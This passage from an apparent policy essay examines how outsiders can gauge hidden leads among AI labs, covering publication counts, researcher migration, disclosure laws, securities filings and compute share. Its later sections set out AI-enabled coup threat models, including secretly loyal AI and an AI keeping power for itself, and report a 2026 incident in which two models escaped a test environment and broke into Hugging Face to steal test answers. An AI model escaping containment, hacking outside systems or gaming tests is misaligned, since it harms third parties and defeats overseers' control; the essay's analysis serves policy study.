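American institutions' authorships still rose as their share fell, because the conference nearly doubled in size. Scaled up to all accepted papers, the samples imply that American institutions had about 3,200 authorships in 2019 and 5,200 in 2022, while Chinese institutions went from about 600 to 3,500. The later year was also unusual. MIT Technology Review (2024) suggests that pandemic travel restrictions and hostile questioning at the American border may have kept some Chinese researchers away. These figures are not a reliable guide to 2026.

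The definition of "top" also changed between the editions. MacroPolo's most elite group, roughly the top 2%, consists of authors whose papers the conference chose for oral presentation. In 2022 the conference chose 190 of 10,411 submissions, or 1.8%, but in 2019 it chose only 0.5%. Comparing the two elite groups therefore partly means comparing a narrow group with a much broader one.

Other ways of choosing papers can reverse the order of the two countries, as figures from Stanford HAI's 2026 index show alongside MacroPolo's:

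| What the analyst counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Citations of AI publications, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 | 46 papers | 41 papers |
| Authors at NeurIPS 2022, by workplace | 42% | 28% |
| Notable AI models of 2025 | 50 models | 30 models |

China has 2.4 times as many publications as the United States, but the United States is ahead on the more selective measures. Its lead among the most-cited papers, which was 64 to 33 in 2021, is shrinking.

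MacroPolo prefers conference papers to citations because survey articles collect citations easily, some groups of researchers cite one another to raise their counts, and cultural biases affect whose work people notice. It also found that citation-based studies tend to give China a larger share, especially when they cover a very large number of papers and set a low citation threshold.

The rankings also differ in how they count joint papers. Stanford HAI credits a paper once to each country involved, so its national totals for the top 100 papers add up to more than 100. MacroPolo's ranking of institutions divides each paper equally among its authors, so a paper by two authors at American universities and one at a Chinese university would give the American universities two thirds of the credit.

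Missing data can matter more than either rule. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39% of the publications from 2024, a jump it thinks probably reflects changes in its database. The American share of publications fell by three percentage points that year, and missing addresses may account for some of that fall.

### Who stays in the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace went back to MacroPolo's 2019 sample to see whether Chinese researchers had since left the United States. The sample included 100 people with a first degree from China who were studying or working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

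That is a loss of about 2.3% a year and is close to the historical pattern, in which around 90% of Chinese researchers who came for a doctorate stayed for the long term. With only 100 people, the 95% interval for the share that stayed is about 79% to 92%. The study may also slightly overcount those who stayed, because it classifies institutions by the location of their headquarters. Someone who moved to an American company's laboratory in Beijing would apparently still count as having stayed.

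A retention rate also counts every researcher equally. If a few people matter far more than the rest, the United States could keep 87% of its researchers and still lose much of what the group knows. One of the ten who left for China was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3. Another founded a start-up, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

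The follow-up can't include people who never came, and Sheehan and Zhuang think more Chinese researchers are choosing to stay in China. The 2022 study doesn't give the share of Chinese-origin researchers who work at Chinese institutions, but its other figures allow an estimate. If nearly everyone at those institutions took their first degree in China, that share is roughly the institutions' share of all authors divided by the Chinese-origin share of all authors. For 2019 this gives 11/29, or 38%, close to the actual 37%. For 2022 it gives 28/47, or about 60%.

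Newer migration figures are of little help because the database Stanford HAI uses, from a company called Zeki, leaves out China. Among the countries it covers, net migration of AI authors and inventors to the United States fell from an average of about 325 a month at the peak in 2022 to 26 a month in 2025. The 2025 rate is roughly 300 people a year, in a country where Zeki counts 220,520 of them. Some of the fall may reflect a delay in the data, because Zeki finds people through their papers, datasets and models. A researcher who has just moved may not appear in the new country's count until they release something there, and one who joins a secretive lab may never appear.

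### DeepSeek's staff

Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied one Chinese lab, DeepSeek, in much more detail. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, they used OpenAlex, a free database of papers and authors, to look up the careers of 223 people named in DeepSeek's first five papers. An update from the Hoover Institution (2026), a policy institute at Stanford, adds the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

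| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the authors whose careers are known have never studied or held a post outside China. If the 85 authors with no known affiliation are included, the share would be 65% if all of them had purely Chinese careers and 41% if none did. The true share is probably closer to 65%, because the authors without this information in the first study had published very little, which suggests that they were mostly juniors who had had little time to go abroad.

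A more serious problem is that OpenAlex has probably merged the records of some DeepSeek staff with those of other people of the same name, which is easy to do because many different Chinese names look identical in Latin letters. Zegart and Johnston's list of American institutions includes a fuel-cell company, Pfizer and Boston Children's Hospital, which appears as one DeepSeek author's current affiliation.

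Records that merge different people add foreign employers, making DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. They also add other people's papers, which could partly explain why the authors with American affiliations seem the most accomplished, with an average of 4,108 citations in the update.

Both Hoover studies also argue that the United States is training researchers who then leave. In the update, 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But this figure doesn't measure how well the United States retains researchers, because the sample includes only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. Suppose that 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States and 870 stay. DeepSeek would hire its American-trained staff almost entirely from the other 130, so nearly all of those hires would be returnees. The Carnegie follow-up is a better guide to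 retention because it tracks where people at American institutions later went.

The evidence that China's own system for training researchers has grown is stronger. The growth appears both in a random sample of conference authors and in the staff list of a leading lab, and the most likely error in the Hoover data would understate it. China can evidently staff a lab like DeepSeek mainly with people who trained at home. Zegart and Johnston point out that export controls on chips do nothing about that.

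### What an author list hides

News reports often described DeepSeek's staff as young and untested, which Zegart and Johnston dispute by comparing their citations with those of the 265 people listed as authors on OpenAI's o1 system card. The 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the OpenAI group. But this compares DeepSeek's core team with everyone on OpenAI's list. The median for all DeepSeek authors was lower than OpenAI's, at 249. The averages are further apart, at 1,059 for DeepSeek and 4,403 for OpenAI, because a few people at OpenAI are cited very heavily.

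The rise in DeepSeek's median citation count from 249 to 681 within about a year is even weaker evidence of skill. The Hoover Institution attributes it partly to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. Everyone on a paper's author list is also credited with all of its citations, whatever their role. The V3 paper lists 197 authors, of whom 30 worked only on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance.

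DeepSeek has also changed whom it counts as an author. Its first paper listed 53 people from the business, compliance, annotation and design teams as contributors but not authors, and 40 of them became authors on later papers. Some of the apparent growth in its research staff therefore comes from this change. The R1 paper is more useful because it marks 18 of its 194 contributors as core. To learn what kind of experience produced R1, an analyst would do better to check those 18 careers by hand than to average the records of all 194.

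### Why the counts fail for secretive labs

These methods work worst for the labs that people most want to compare. Suppose that a lab has N researchers, that each produces r valuable results a year, and that the lab publishes a fraction s of them. Outsiders see

P = N × r × s

papers. A lab that publishes 5% of its results looks a tenth as productive as an equally good lab that publishes half. Outsiders can't correct for this, because they don't know s. The papers they do see are also a biased selection if the lab holds back whatever would help its rivals most.

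Citation counts appear to understate the research ability of industry as a whole. According to Stanford HAI, companies on their own produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those from 2024. Yet companies made over 90% of the notable models of 2025.

In July 2026, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for work on unreliable research, and his co-authors posted a bioRxiv preprint on AI start-ups worth at least $1 billion. They found 2,077 publications, but more than half of the companies had no qualifying paper. OpenAI had nearly 40% of the citations. Megvii, a Chinese image-recognition company, came second, and Anthropic was seventh, behind the driverless-car companies Waymo and Momenta.

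Anthropic made some of the best models of 2026, so this can't be a ranking of who is ahead in language models. A company that publishes no papers doesn't necessarily have secrets, either. Many AI start-ups build products on other companies' models and may have little research to publish. They score zero on a count of papers, as does a company that keeps excellent methods to itself.

OpenAI's high citation total is also a poor guide to its present strength. Much of it probably comes from papers the company published when it was more open, and some of their authors have left. Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, later helped found Anthropic, but new citations of that paper still count for OpenAI. Citations of the transformer paper likewise still count for Google, although most of the paper's authors have left the company.

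Analysts can avoid this problem by attaching citations to people instead of companies. They could look up what the people named on a lab's latest release had published before joining, which would at least show whom the lab had recruited. This method would still undervalue anyone who has spent their career inside a lab. If two equally good researchers finished their doctorates in 2021, and one stayed at a university while the other joined a lab that publishes nothing, the second one's publication record would stop in 2021. Half of the people listed as authors on OpenAI's o1 system card had 338 citations or fewer, and we can't tell from their records which of them were beginners and which had done their best work in private.

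## What governments can make labs disclose

The law can require a lab that publishes no papers to disclose its methods, its models' capabilities, how it uses the models internally, or the chips and money behind them, either publicly or to a regulator in confidence. As of December 2026, no major AI law requires labs to publish their training methods, but the European Union can demand a confidential description of them. California collects confidential reports on the risks of labs' internal models. The public has learned most about one lab's spending from a stock market filing.

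### The European Union

The EU's rules require the most disclosure about methods. *Article 53* of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different kinds of task. Providers must keep up-to-date documentation of how they trained and tested each model, and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request.

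The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires a model's documentation to include its architecture, number of parameters, training techniques, main design choices and the reasons for them, data sources, and the compute and energy used in training. OpenAI left nearly all of this out of its GPT-4 report.

The AI Office may learn much less about methods than the list suggests. Most large labs have signed a voluntary Code of Practice whose standard documentation form recommends only a few hundred words on the training process. A lab could write that it used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is true of most reasoning models, without explaining what made its own version better. The form is stricter about numbers, and the AI Office gets training compute and parameter counts to two significant figures.

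Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Both must still provide the documentation, but they don't have to use the form.

Companies that build a model into their own products get the shorter description in Annex XII of the EU AI Act. They see only a range for the number of parameters on the code of practice's form. The public gets a summary of the training content, which covers the main sources of data but not the details of how the lab filtered them.

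A lab can't refuse the AI Office's request just because the answer contains a trade secret, but officials must keep the information confidential, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. They may ask only for what they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Madden's *The EU AI Act's disclosure requirements and legal privilege* discusses possible exceptions for communications with lawyers. These exceptions probably protect little about methods, because an engineer's description of a training run is not legal advice.

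Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

The main gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A lab that keeps its best model for its own researchers may therefore not have to provide documentation on it, even if that model is the source of its lead.

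### California

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers internal models more directly. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The bill's text requires these large developers to publish a framework describing how they apply national and international standards. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the framework must also cover how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, secure their systems and govern themselves. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part.

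The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a particular kind of danger, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's digest of the law, so the office may know about a dangerous internal model long before the public does.

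A summary of risk need not reveal a model's capabilities. A lab whose internal model had tripled the speed of its research could report that it considered the risk of losing control to be low, without mentioning the speedup.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and to say whether the incident involved internal use. The state may pass these reports to the legislature or the federal government, but must first consider the risk to the developer's trade secrets (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law protects some safety staff who report dangers to the authorities, so the state doesn't depend entirely on the lab's account.

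A lab may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can at least see that something is missing, which they can't when a lab doesn't write a paper.

### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final version on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version is close to California's law. It covers risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and lets developers redact trade secrets from the report they publish with each new model (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

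The biggest difference in New York's law may be who enforces it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to write rules. The department might use that power to ask for more detail about internal models without waiting for a new law.

Both state laws could face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would need to persuade a court or Congress to block it.

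The federal government had its own reporting rule for a little over a year. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report in confidence on training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision, had to disclose each cluster's location and computing power.

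Because this rule covered training plans, the government would have learned about large models that a lab never meant to release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished that regulation when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

| Rule | Methods | Capabilities | Internal use | Resources | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
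| EU AI Act | Description, to the regulator on request | Test results, to the regulator on request | Mostly exempt before release | Training compute and energy, to the regulator on request | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Public risk summary, with redactions | Confidential risk summaries | Nothing | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing | Much as in California | Much as in California | Little | Starts 1 January 2027 |
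| US order of 2023 | Nothing specific | Confidential safety test results | Covered if the model was large enough | Confidential reports on training runs and clusters | Revoked January 2025 |

Compute thresholds are least useful for detecting a lead in methods. If methods improve threefold a year, a lab two years ahead could match a rival's 10^26-FLOP model using about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, well below California's threshold. The EU imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took less than half that.

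### What investors learn

American securities law, though not written with AI in mind, has made one lab publicly disclose much more about its resources than SB 53 has. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and investors can sue if it leaves any of that out.

Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October, so the SEC had almost five months to examine a draft that the public could not see.

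An amendment of 2 November added third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments and on a charge related to employees' donations. California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes that quarter.

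Anthropic also disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases over about two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $121.3 billion of that is for Google's cloud. These figures are only a rough guide to the number of chips, because Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term compute than for the same compute under a long contract, so a larger bill can reflect either more chips or higher prices.

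The filings also contain information about internal use that California's law would keep confidential. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, so the amount of code is a poor measure of research speed.

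*Anthropic's risk factors include the end of humanity* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the October filing as a plan to have AI improve itself and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

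These statements support the view that private methods can give a growing lead, but the company had reasons to make them even if that view is wrong. Investors sue over risks that a company left out, but seldom over risks that never came true, so lawyers tend to include every risk. A claim that AI is speeding up the company's research also helps sell its shares. The word "imminently" is somewhat stronger evidence than the rest, because Anthropic based it on internal estimates and added it only a week after the first public filing.

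The filings are less helpful on staff and trade secrets. Nolan lists the reputation of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, among the risks. Technology companies routinely warn that they depend on key employees and trade secrets, without naming the researchers or describing the secrets. A listed company must report the departure of its chief executive or a director within four business days, but it usually has no such duty when a star researcher leaves. It must also file its most important contracts, though it can black out terms confidential and not material to investors.

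Outsiders can sometimes learn about a private lab from other companies' filings. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, counts 999 filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, before Anthropic had made any public filing of its own. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for xAI's compute, and the deal became public through a SpaceX filing. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules would have made that price public.

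Securities law has two large gaps as a source of evidence about AI. First, the duty to disclose is owed to investors. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI companies should also have to produce a second prospectus about risks to the public. Second, a lab can avoid most of these duties by staying private, and OpenAI has not listed its shares. Anthropic accepted the duties in return for raising about $79 billion before fees, with 956 million new shares priced at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind is part of a company so large that the company's accounts don't show how many chips the lab uses.

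### What labs disclose voluntarily

The US federal government now relies mainly on labs' cooperation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

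The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company now has until the end of the year to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor, but faces no penalty for missing the date. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have also scheduled reviews by their boards for January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

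The auditors' job is to monitor safety, not to find out who is ahead, but they could still learn a lot about a hidden lead if they get access to unreleased models. How much of this the government learns will depend on whom the auditors report to. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, and his agencies would certainly like to know how American labs compare with one another and with China's.

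In November, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would go further, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside labs, and let the government block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will host evaluators whatever its rivals do but wants the other measures to apply to all labs.

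If methods improve threefold a year, a lab that paused research for 60 to 90 days while its rivals continued would give up an advantage equivalent to multiplying its compute by 1.2 to 1.3. A delay that affected only AI-assisted research would set it back less. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic can afford evaluators more easily than a start-up can, but a law limited to frontier labs would spare most start-ups.

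Labs also sometimes warn the government about what their models have found. Before December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told American officials about unpublished weaknesses in cryptography. The National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

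The government learned from these warnings that the labs had unusually capable systems, without needing to know how the labs had built them. But it learned this only because the labs chose to disclose it, and a lab may hesitate to give another warning if the first leads to a request to stop work.

### Whether labs should have to disclose more

The case for wider disclosure is that governments are making decisions about export controls, security and safety without knowing who is ahead or why. A regulator could estimate the size of a hidden lead without learning a single method. For example, two labs might report in confidence that their best internal models scored the same on the same tests, but that one used 10^26 FLOP in training and the other used 3 × 10^26. The first lab would then have an efficiency multiplier of 3 over the second.

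The multiplier would also reflect differences in data and distillation, and it would exclude compute spent on experiments unless the regulator asked for that too. It would still be a much better estimate than outsiders can make from public models. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires labs to report both numbers for their internal models.

A serious objection is that the regulator's files would attract thieves. In 2016 hackers got into EDGAR, the SEC's own filing system, and the SEC later alleged that traders had made at least $4.1 million using companies' unpublished results taken from it. Foreign spies would probably try harder to steal a frontier lab's methods.

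Suppose five labs each have a 5% chance per year of losing their best methods to a thief, and a regulator that holds descriptions of all five labs' methods has the same chance of a breach. The central file raises each lab's risk to 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. It also raises the chance that all five lose their methods in the same year from about one in three million to just over 5%.

A thief would learn less from a description in a regulator's file than from a lab's own code, but a few hundred words are enough to explain an idea as simple as Chinchilla scaling.

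Publishing the details would help rivals, who wouldn't have to steal them. Anthropic gave this as a reason for redacting METR's report, and it applies to foreign rivals as much as American ones. If a government forced its own labs to publish their methods so that it could measure the country's lead, it could reduce that lead.

The usual reply is to have labs report capabilities but not methods. This removes most of the danger, but news of a sudden jump would still prompt rivals to look for the method behind it. A regulator could reduce this problem by receiving exact scores immediately and publishing only broad ranges several months later.

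Labs could also cheat by reporting low scores to avoid attention, so a regulator would have to run some of the tests itself and would need enough skill to get the model's best performance.

Inspecting methods on site is safer than collecting them in a central file. Inspectors could read documents on the lab's own computers and take away only their conclusions. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar under its Additional Protocol, which lets countries restrict what nuclear inspectors see to protect commercially sensitive information. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest that a lab can host outsiders for a long time, although Anthropic agreed to that visit and controlled what METR could publish.

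Inspectors would still remember what they read. If each person who knows a method has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, adding five inspectors to a hundred employees who know it raises the yearly risk only from 63% to 65%. If ten employees know it, adding five inspectors raises the risk from about 10% to 14%. Inspection therefore adds little risk for methods that most of a lab's researchers use, and much more for its most closely guarded secrets. An inspector who visits several labs could also unintentionally carry ideas between them, and California law would make it hard to stop a private auditor from later joining one of the labs.

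Inspectors also need a way to find models that a lab has not declared. They could compare the lab's list of training runs and experiments with its chips' usage logs, and compare the logs with its computing bills. For a listed company such as Anthropic, they could check the bills against the audited accounts. If a large share of chip use was for work missing from the list, the inspectors could start by asking about that work.

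## What hidden leads mean for who holds power

A government without inspectors inside the labs has to look for dangerous concentrations of power from outside, and the easiest thing to watch is each lab's share of compute. But a government that relies on compute share can misidentify the leading lab or underestimate its lead.

### How compute share can mislead

Suppose that three labs hold 50, 30 and 20 units of compute. The smallest has an efficiency multiplier of 3, and the other two have no advantage in methods. The smallest lab's chips then do the work of 60 units, and the total rises from 100 to 140. The three effective shares are

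50/140, 30/140 and 60/140,

or about 36%, 21% and 43%. The lab that looked least important is in front.

The smallest lab needs a multiplier M above 2.5 to pass the largest, because 20 × M must be more than 50. If methods improve threefold a year, a lead in methods of about ten months would be enough. The lead would have to be about a year at Tadepalli's pooled rate of 2.5-fold, and less than five months at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. Rivals usually trail by less than ten months in public releases, but OpenAI may have had its reasoning method about ten months before DeepSeek did.

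The effect on concentration depends on which lab has the better method:

| Lab with a multiplier of 3 | Largest lab's share | Middle lab's share | Smallest lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Smallest | 36% | 21% | 43% |
| Middle | 31% | 56% | 13% |
| Largest | 75% | 15% | 10% |

If the smallest lab has the secret method, power is spread a little more evenly than chip counts suggest. If the largest lab has it, that lab has three quarters of the effective compute, but anyone counting chips would put its share at half. Large labs are probably more likely to find such a method, since they can run more experiments.

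Even a lab's share of effective compute can be a misleading measure of its power. If only one lab's model can break into a well-defended network, a rival with 90% as much effective compute may have nothing comparable. A lab could also move chips from serving customers to running its own agents, which would give its leaders more AI labour without changing its share.

### Exclusive access as a route to power

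Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Until now, a coup has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI can do their jobs, the plotters no longer need their cooperation.

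"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, then wait for governments and armies to adopt those systems. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. A lab might create this third danger by automating its own research, pulling ahead of its rivals and keeping the resulting model for a handful of executives or officials, who could run a huge number of copies.

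Some of these steps need secrecy much more than others:

| Step | How much it depends on secrecy |
|---|---|
| A lab pulls far ahead | It needs secret methods, unless it has far more compute than its rivals |
| It keeps its best model internal | It has to withhold the model, though not the fact that it exists. Hiding that too would leave others less time to prepare |
| A few insiders use the model to gain power | They have to hide this from colleagues who might object |
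| Someone builds in a hidden loyalty | The plan fails if anyone discovers it in time |
| A leader replaces soldiers and officials with obedient AI | The leader could do this openly, and perhaps legally |

Labs already withhold some of their strongest models. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

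An accident in July hinted at what such a model could do in the wrong hands. Two OpenAI models, one of them an internal research prototype, escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. But exclusive access to a strong hacking model did not make the target helpless. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

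### Objections to the coup argument

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson responds to people who dismiss the scenario as science fiction. He says that military coups have been common where people could get away with them, and that democracy has been the exception in history. He also argues that countries have needed healthy, empowered citizens to compete, and that AI could remove this need. His reply shows that a coup is possible, but not how likely one is in a country with strong courts and a professional army.

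*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power is not by itself a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Davidson and his co-authors explain why soldiers and officials might stop being a check on that power. But an army would probably take years to replace its people with AI, and the leads that outsiders can observe last only months. A short lead would be most dangerous if it let a group take control of existing weapons or government systems.

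Governments can also restrict what labs do with powerful models. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. But a government that decides who may use the best models could itself become the small group with exclusive access.

The AI might also disobey the plotters, either by refusing to help or by helping and then keeping the power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could still weaken every human check on power before learning whether the AI will obey.

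Releasing everything to everyone would prevent exclusive access, but it would also give dangerous abilities to criminals and hostile states. Davidson and his co-authors prefer sharing access among several institutions that can watch one another.

### Researchers as a check on their employers

For now, a lab's leaders need skilled people to build and run their models, and those people can object or leave. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, calls them society's first and last line of defence. It cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people worldwide knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number is surely too low today, when so many developers are within months of the frontier, but labs still compete fiercely for the best researchers.

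On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They warned that AI progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

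Of those first signatories, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A count based on LinkedIn staff numbers in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts the share of employees who signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

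It is hard to say what the letter changed. By 12 September Amodei and Altman were both calling for AI development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). But Altman may have been reacting to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed a week before the letter. He said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, saying that China would not pause, although the letter had asked only for the means to arrange a joint pause.

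Staff pressure had a clearer effect on OpenAI's politics. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that backs the AI industry. In May, employees pressed the company's head of global affairs about its links to the fund, and on 1 June OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the fund, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. By July, seven employees had given more than $215,000 to an opposing fund, according to Fearn's (2026) *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

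Brockman then dropped plans to give another $25 million, according to the October Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). The employees had donated less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given, so the risk of losing staff probably mattered more than the donations themselves.

Curi also reports that OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers and other employees say they helped bring about this change. OpenAI says its policy depends mainly on how quickly its technology is advancing. Curi's sources also say executives were already adapting to public anger and safety incidents. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

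Staff have also lost some of these disputes. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an earlier letter urging their companies to resist pressure to loosen limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Google still signed its Pentagon deal in April.

In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the information.

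Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that whistleblowers are vital for identifying dangers from internal models, but that executives reasonably fear staff will reveal trade secrets. Strict confidentiality protects a lab's methods but makes justified warnings riskier to give, which is a basic problem with relying on employees to expose dangers.

### Whether researchers are an elite of their own

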